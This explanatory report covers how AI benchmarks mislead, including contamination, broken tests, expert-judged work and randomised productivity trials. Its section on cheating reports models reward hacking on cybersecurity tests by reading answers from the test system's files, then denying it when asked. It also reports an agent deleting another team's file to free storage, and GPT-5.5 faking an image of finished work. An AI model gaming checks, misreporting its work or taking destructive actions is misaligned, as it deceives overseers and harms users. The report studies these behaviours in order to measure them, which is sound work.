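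By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report did not mention, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others checked for extra features. In one case, the tests covered three bugs but the bug report described only one.

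The 59.4% rate applies only to problems that o3 often failed and shouldn't be assumed for the whole test. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those without luck or inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which the leader had almost reached.

Some models had memorized details of the problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the bug report didn't require and that the project had added in a later version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, for up to 15 turns per problem, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another word for word. Gemini 3 Flash output the details of a problem when given only its identification number.

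This is strong evidence of contamination, but not of fraud, because the fixes are public. The effect on scores is harder to establish. If memorization explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, it added about six points to the model's score, as much as the best score had gained in six months. But some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and models may also have memorized fixes that they could have written anyway.

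OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that others do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit examined whether the benchmark's tests correctly identify working fixes, which is a narrower question than whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### The replacement also failed

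OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which software flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, marked 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the test). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

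Tests that are too strict lower scores by rejecting good fixes, and tests that check too little raise them by accepting incomplete ones. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If the other broken tasks, 24.7% of the total, had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, whether by guessing the unstated requirements, remembering the original code or finding a shortcut.

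A flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly, because every model faces the same flaws, but small differences are less trustworthy. PitchBook cited Claude Opus 4.8's 10.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. That lead amounts to about 77 tasks, and the benchmark contained over 200 broken ones. Part of the lead could come from being better at guessing what the hidden tests check for.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and its own products compete on these tests, so it could have an interest in retiring one on which its rivals do well. But it also found contamination in its own model, showed examples of the faults, and publicly reversed its recommendation. AI agents made the second audit much easier than it would have been earlier, so test makers can now check their questions more thoroughly before anyone relies on them.

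### Practice for the test

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still prepare its model for the test. It can train the model on thousands of other bug reports with hidden tests, or on school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. This is normal practice and breaks no rule, but it makes models hard to compare, since one may score higher only because it was trained on more problems like those in the test.

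*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a small experiment on training with Arena data. The researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. They compared each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena requests with those of a Meta model. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the exam-style test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

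The researchers conclude that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. But MMLU is a poor test of that, because it consists of multiple-choice questions and the training was for answering open requests. People who ask a chatbot the kinds of things Arena's voters ask might have found the third version more useful. A language model judged the answers, though, so part of the improvement may have been a shift toward a style that this model rates highly.

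Comparisons are fairer when every model gets the same preparation before testing. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared older and newer open-weight models on MMLU and GSM8K. The newer models scored higher for the same amount of computing power. That advantage largely disappeared after the researchers trained all the models on the same practice material, which suggests that much of it came from preparation.

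Those models are old now, but the method is still useful. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks often ranked the models differently without preparation, but the rankings agreed much more closely once the models had been prepared. Some of the disagreement therefore came from uneven practice rather than lasting differences in what the models were good at.

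Equal preparation is a good way to find the model with the most potential, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents, for example. Most customers, however, use a model without training it further. If one developer has already trained its model to fix Python bugs and another hasn't, a Python programmer benefits from that training, even though an audit would subtract its effect from the score. Such training makes the score misleading when the customer's work differs from the test, as it would for a programmer who works in another language. Outsiders usually need a model's weights to carry out equal preparation, so they can't easily apply the method to the leading closed models.

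### Who may see the questions

In November 2024, Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

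Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. It admitted that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the results.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the public model was different from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems. Both scores are long out of date, but the arrangement left outsiders relying on a verbal promise. A developer can also gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning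 which branches of mathematics to focus on.

### When the model does the cheating

Models can also cheat on a test without their developers intending it. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a computer usually checks whether they have. An agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking on a benchmark raises the agent's score if nobody notices.

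Cheating can raise scores considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other cases they looked up published solutions, read the answer from the testing system's own files, or found a similar shortcut. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, it fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, though four models cheated more when warned. Solutions to such puzzles are often online, so models probably cheat more on this test than on most. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in only 0.3% of its records of one cybersecurity benchmark, but NIST warned that its method could miss cases.

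Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A more reliable method is to plant loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent has used one, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does.

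In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent did this by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

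| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order at the top is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Models from the same developer also differ. Google's figure is 8.0% for one model and 62.8% for another, and Anthropic's newer Opus cheats less than its older one. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a lot, and a buyer should consider the particular model as well as its developer.

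This measure is closer to what users care about than most test scores. A customer whose agent deletes a colleague's file is worse off even if the agent reports success. But it is still a test score, and developers could train for it now that it is public. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret to make that harder. It also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

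### Telling the causes apart

An outside auditor can separate some of these causes by retesting models under different conditions. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 12 points on a coding test. When the auditor runs both again, the lead falls to 10, so 2 points were luck. On newly written problems of the same kind, it falls to 7, so 3 points probably came from remembered answers. After both models have had the same practice, 4 points remain. Those 4 points are the best estimate of a general improvement in programming, provided the auditor has also checked for cheating.

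No published audit has taken a leading model through all these steps. The studies of Arena can estimate how much luck raised the chosen variant's score, because that depends mainly on the number of variants and votes, but without the private scores they can't show how much better that variant actually was. OpenAI's audits found that models had memorized answers, but didn't establish how many points this added. Preparing all models equally can remove the effect of narrow training, but this is mostly possible for open-weight models.

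Fraud is the hardest to identify, because it depends on what a developer knew and intended. If a model recites a test's answers, its developer may have collected them from the web by accident or added them to the training data deliberately, and the score would be the same. An auditor would need the developer's training records to find out which happened.

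## Expert judgement: whether the work would be accepted

A model can pass a sound test without cheating and still produce work that a professional would reject. SWE-bench Verified runs hidden tests on a model's code, but in a real project someone also reads new code before accepting it, and may reject a working fix because it would be hard to maintain. Several research teams have therefore asked experts to judge models' work. In these studies, the model works alone from the instructions and files it is given, and an expert then decides whether the result is good enough.

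### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of code that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

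Maintainers don't always agree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

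METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the gap, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the gap look too large.

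Fussiness among the maintainers doesn't seem to explain the result. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting any change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their automated ones. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported bug, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were just poor code, wordy or inconsistent with the project's style. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but far more of its failures were due to poor code quality, the least serious of these problems.

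METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor revises their work after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The review was lenient in one respect, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. It was also less thorough than usual, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks.

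All five models are now at least a year old, so the study is a poor guide to how much of today's AI code maintainers would accept. Maintainers' acceptance also rose over time, so the study doesn't show that the benchmark was useless for comparing models. Acceptance may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but that difference mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that led the field at their release. Test makers have since adopted the maintainers' standard. The AI company Cognition's private benchmark, FrontierCode, grades 132 tasks on whether a maintainer would merge the change, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

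### GDPval: office work against a professional's version

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this kind for work outside programming. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the largest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals in these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The work takes a professional seven hours on average, and an average of five other people reviewed each task before it went into the test.

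One task for audio and video technicians is to draw up a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Another professional from the same occupation gets the request and two or more unlabelled versions, and ranks them. A comparison takes over an hour. Style can still reveal which model produced a version, as OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

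In the first results, from 2025, the experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's. A model exactly level with the professionals would score slightly over 50%, because ties count in its favour. By April 2026 the top score was 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

These rates show how often a model's work won or drew a comparison, which isn't quite the same as whether it would be accepted. An expert can prefer one of two stage plans and still be unwilling to send either to a venue. The test also leaves out a good part of most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need private company software, conversation with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and they put all the necessary background into the request. When they gave a model less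 background, its results got worse.

### The Remote Labor Index: would the client pay?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from past freelance work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, bought samples from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The 240 projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, any files the freelancer needed and the work the freelancer delivered. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

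The evaluators, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, compare the model's result with the freelancer's. They pass it only if it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Each project is decided by a majority of three evaluators. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Many of the failures were obvious even without expertise. There were corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of the deliverables, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

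Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. But the researchers rechecked every result the evaluators had passed, and some failures, such as corrupt files, are hard to dispute. They expect agreement to fall as models' work improves and becomes harder to judge.

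Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5, an earlier figure that covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

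Part of the rise from the previous best score of 4.17% comes from a better setup. For the new round, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. These conditions are probably closer to how a company would use the models, but they make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

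### One model, 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but passed 6.3% of the freelance projects. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly past freelance projects, in 23 categories |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average |
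| What the judge decides | Which version is better | Whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| Whether the judge knows which is human | Not officially | Yes |
| Best result in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased, so longer projects don't seem to explain the gap of nearly 80 points. The judging rules probably matter more. An evaluator who knows which version the professional made may look harder for faults in the other one, and a single serious fault is enough for a rejection. But the rules alone are unlikely to produce a gap this large, because evaluators in both tests judge whether the model's work is at least as good as a person's.

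The main reason is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while Mazeika and colleagues set out to cover the design, video and audio work that earlier tests had left out. Even in 2025, the few projects that models completed were mostly in writing, data collection, image generation and sound editing. A model can check a report by rereading it, but to check a 3D design of a bathroom it has to open design software, rotate the room and notice that a wall is missing, which current agents do badly.

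The mix of tasks in a test can determine a model's overall score. If experts accept 85% of a model's documents and 6% of its multimedia projects, the model would score 77% on a test with nine documents for every multimedia project, and 14% with the ratio reversed. An accountancy firm or an animation studio would learn more from results on its own kind of work than from the average.

The Remote Labor Index is also a selective sample of freelance work. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which might have been hard for models. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the project's website, though programming is what models do best. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject GDPval's approach of choosing work by its share of the economy. They tested fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as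 chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12%.

Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but add that even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. There is also some evidence that progress is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that models had improved steadily across most of them instead of leaping ahead on a few.

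### Once the test is in the announcement

OpenAI gave GDPval a prominent place in the GPT-5.5 announcement, so developers now have a reason to raise this score as well. OpenAI also chose the tasks itself, but it has a fairly strong defence against a charge of bias. It published its rule for choosing occupations, its grading method and 220 of the tasks with their files, and a competitor's model scored highest in its first results. Outsiders can run the published tasks, and Artificial Analysis does so for its own ranking, GDPval-AA.

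Publishing the tasks also lets every developer practise on them. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points simply by telling it to turn its files into images and check the layouts. This removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. Customers would want that fixed too, so in this case the product improved along with the score.

The incentive to score well could also lead developers to favour appearance over accuracy. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly, yet Claude came first. If graders notice an attractive slide sooner than a wrong total, a developer can gain points by improving how the slides look.

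The best GDPval score rose by 37 points in about half a year, but that alone doesn't show whether developers have begun to train for the test, since models improved at nearly everything in those months. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material in its overall index to 40% to make the index harder to game. One of its private tests, AA-Briefcase, consists of office work, as GDPval does. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase that month, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and both were also ahead of Astra on the public GDPval tasks in November. The order might well have differed between the two tests if one developer had gained much more than the others from practising on public tasks, though three models are too few to settle the matter.

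OpenAI could provide a better check, because it has 1,100 GDPval tasks that it never published. If a model did much better on the 220 public tasks than on comparable private ones, practice on the public tasks would be the likely reason. The Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable to this problem because 230 of its 240 projects are secret, but this also means that outsiders can't inspect most of what it measures.

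OpenAI has stopped featuring the original figure. The table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives GDPval-AA ratings instead, with Anthropic's Fable 5 slightly ahead of OpenAI's own best model. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on other tests of computer use and professional work. OpenAI may have dropped the old comparison because scores near 85% left little room to show improvement. It also published a rival's lead in July, which counts against the idea that it was hiding a bad result.

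The replacement, GDPval-AA, compares models' work in pairs and gives each model a rating, like Arena's. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with 1,866 points, and the next two models were within 10 points, well inside the margins of error. The scale is anchored to another AI model, so buyers can't infer from a rating how often a professional would be satisfied with a model's work.

Early versions of GDPval-AA also used a language model as the judge, which can pass more work than people would. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom. The 3D model was malformed, but only someone who opened it would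 have seen that. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so this method is much safer for comparing models than for predicting how much of their work will be usable.

### Accepted, but not yet used

An expert's approval is closer to a user outcome than a test score is, but the expert gives it before anyone has relied on the work and can miss faults that appear in use. A technician can confirm that a band's stage plan puts the drummer's monitor in the right place but overlook a missing cable, which the crew may discover at the venue. A software maintainer may accept a fix and learn only after the next release that it causes a bug.

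Rejected work can also be worth something. If a code change is 80% finished, a programmer may complete it faster than writing a new one. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated savings for a professional who tries the model first and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. In a simple version of this, the task takes H hours by hand, checking the model's result takes r hours, and the result is good enough with probability p. The average time is then

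r + (1 − p) × H.

Trying the model saves time on average when the acceptance rate, p, is greater than r/H, the checking time divided by the time the task takes a person. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, the threshold is 14%. If GDPval's figures were acceptance rates, such a task would have taken an average of 4.7 hours with the best model of 2025 and 2.1 hours with GPT-5.5.

The same reasoning gives a less favourable result for the freelance projects. Their average price is $633, so replacing 15.8% of them would save an average of about $100 per project attempted, before paying anyone to check the results. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. Actual spending was often lower, but a client who used it for every project might still have lost money.

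Both calculations assume that the person checking the work catches every fault. With GPT-5.5, about 15% of results would need redoing. If a busy professional missed a third of those, 5% of all tasks would be delivered with a fault, and the average time would look even better because those tasks wouldn't be redone.

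## Trials with users: whether people do better with the model

An expert who reviews a finished piece of work doesn't see how long someone spent writing instructions for the model, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes. To find out whether AI leaves people better off when that time is counted, researchers need to know how similar people would have done without it. They usually choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. This makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. These randomised trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

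### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these trials, which METR ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. They listed bug fixes and new features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

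Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had forecast a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

The raw difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

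log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

Here AI is 1 if the programmer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The values of a, b and c are those that best fit the data, and e^b − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. An increase of 19% corresponds to a b of about 0.17. The margin of error runs from 2% to 39%, so AI probably slowed these programmers down, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

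Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Domenic, a participant who maintains a browser engine of about a million lines of code, had to keep correcting the AI when it didn't follow the project's style. One task with AI took just over four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, though Domenic points out that it might have taken even longer without AI. Domenic also found some repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do it was like a game. This may be part of why the work felt faster.

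The size of the slowdown is now out of date, because the models and the way programmers use them have changed so much. Becker and colleagues also warned that AI might help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The programmers' misjudgement is a more lasting concern. They were wrong by 39 percentage points about work they had just done themselves, so a firm that only asks its staff whether AI saves time could easily get the wrong answer.

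### A follow-up that programmers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
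| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's second result, a "speedup of -18%", means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, although the minus sign suggests a slowdown. At that rate, a programmer would finish about 22% more tasks in a day (1 divided by 0.82). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the 18% as an established productivity gain. The margins of error for both groups include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

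The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the coin flip would bar them from using AI on about half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI reduces the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. If the programmer enters all ten in the trial, the average saving is 27%. If the programmer leaves out three of the four that AI speeds up most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 13%. Randomly assigning those seven to be done with or without AI still makes the comparison fair, but the tasks are no longer typical of the programmer's work.

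METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low, and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some participants worked on a second task while an agent worked on the first, and then couldn't say how long either had taken. One participant never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

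*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD then estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that these would have resembled the ones that gained most. This is a rough guess about unobserved people and tasks, and TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect. Still, it suggests that the missing tasks would have to be quite different from the submitted ones for the true saving to be, say, 50%.

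Programmers who turn down paid work to keep using AI evidently value it, but speed may not be the reason. In the first trial, many participants kept using Cursor even though AI had made them slower on average, and some said working with AI took less effort.

### Surveys, code counts and a fixed task

When people won't work without AI, researchers have to rely more on other kinds of evidence, such as surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI also makes it easy to do things that aren't worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher would otherwise have looked at in a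 spreadsheet.

METR doubts that the reported gains are all real. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents said on at least two of the questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A company can also measure how much its staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic formula to estimate what this implies for their research as a whole:

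U = M^β.

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output grows, M is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and β is the share of working time that went into code before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. AI may use more lines to do the same job, however. Programmers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for it would reduce M to 4.4 and U to 2.1. Kwa thinks a gain of more than two times is likely, but others at METR disagree. The formula also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most valuable, which is doubtful if they find writing code with AI more fun than the rest of the job.

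Gains in writing code may not reach a firm's customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare how work changed at firms that had adopted AI coding tools and at firms that hadn't yet. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output didn't rise as much. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review new code, wrote more comments on it and sent more of it back. A trial that only measures how long one programmer takes to finish would miss most of that extra work. The timing of adoption wasn't random, though, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the result.

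METR's latest experiment avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

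This large difference between the two models counts against the idea that newer models improve on tests but not for users. But the pilot covers only one task, and a script's speed is easy to measure by computer. The result may be quite different for work whose quality is harder to judge. The comparison also can't show how either group would have done without AI, though a firm that already uses AI may not need to know that if it is only deciding whether a newer model is worth a higher price.

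### Medical advice for the public

A person who asks a chatbot about a headache can't test the answer the way programmers usually can by running their code. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial with 1,298 people in the UK. The participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

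The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. If we assume they relied entirely on the model, they named the right condition in only about 36% of the cases in which the model could identify it (34.5 divided by 94.9). For the course of action, the gap between the model alone and the people using it was much smaller, but the models were wrong so often that over 40% of people would have received the wrong advice even if the conversation had conveyed the model's answer perfectly.

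The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The models sometimes gave misleading answers, and small changes in how a person described the symptoms could change the advice a great deal. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and people couldn't tell them apart.

The participants weren't ill, which could have affected the result in either direction. They had a full written description of the case, which a sick person doesn't have, but a sick person can answer follow-up questions about their own body and has a better reason to keep asking. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, so the trial can't show how well people would do with a current chatbot. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on complete case descriptions without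 helping the people who use it.

### The same questions with and without a user

In the Oxford trial, people described the symptoms in their own words, while the models tested alone got a full case description. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by turning benchmark questions into conversations. The researchers took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, an exam-style test. Participants answered questions after chatting however they liked with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times on its own.

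A model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how often people got that question right with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between questions (0.45 squared). If working with a user had made no difference, the correlation would have been around 0.9. The correlation between the model's accuracy and people's improvement over their own unaided answers was only about 0.26.

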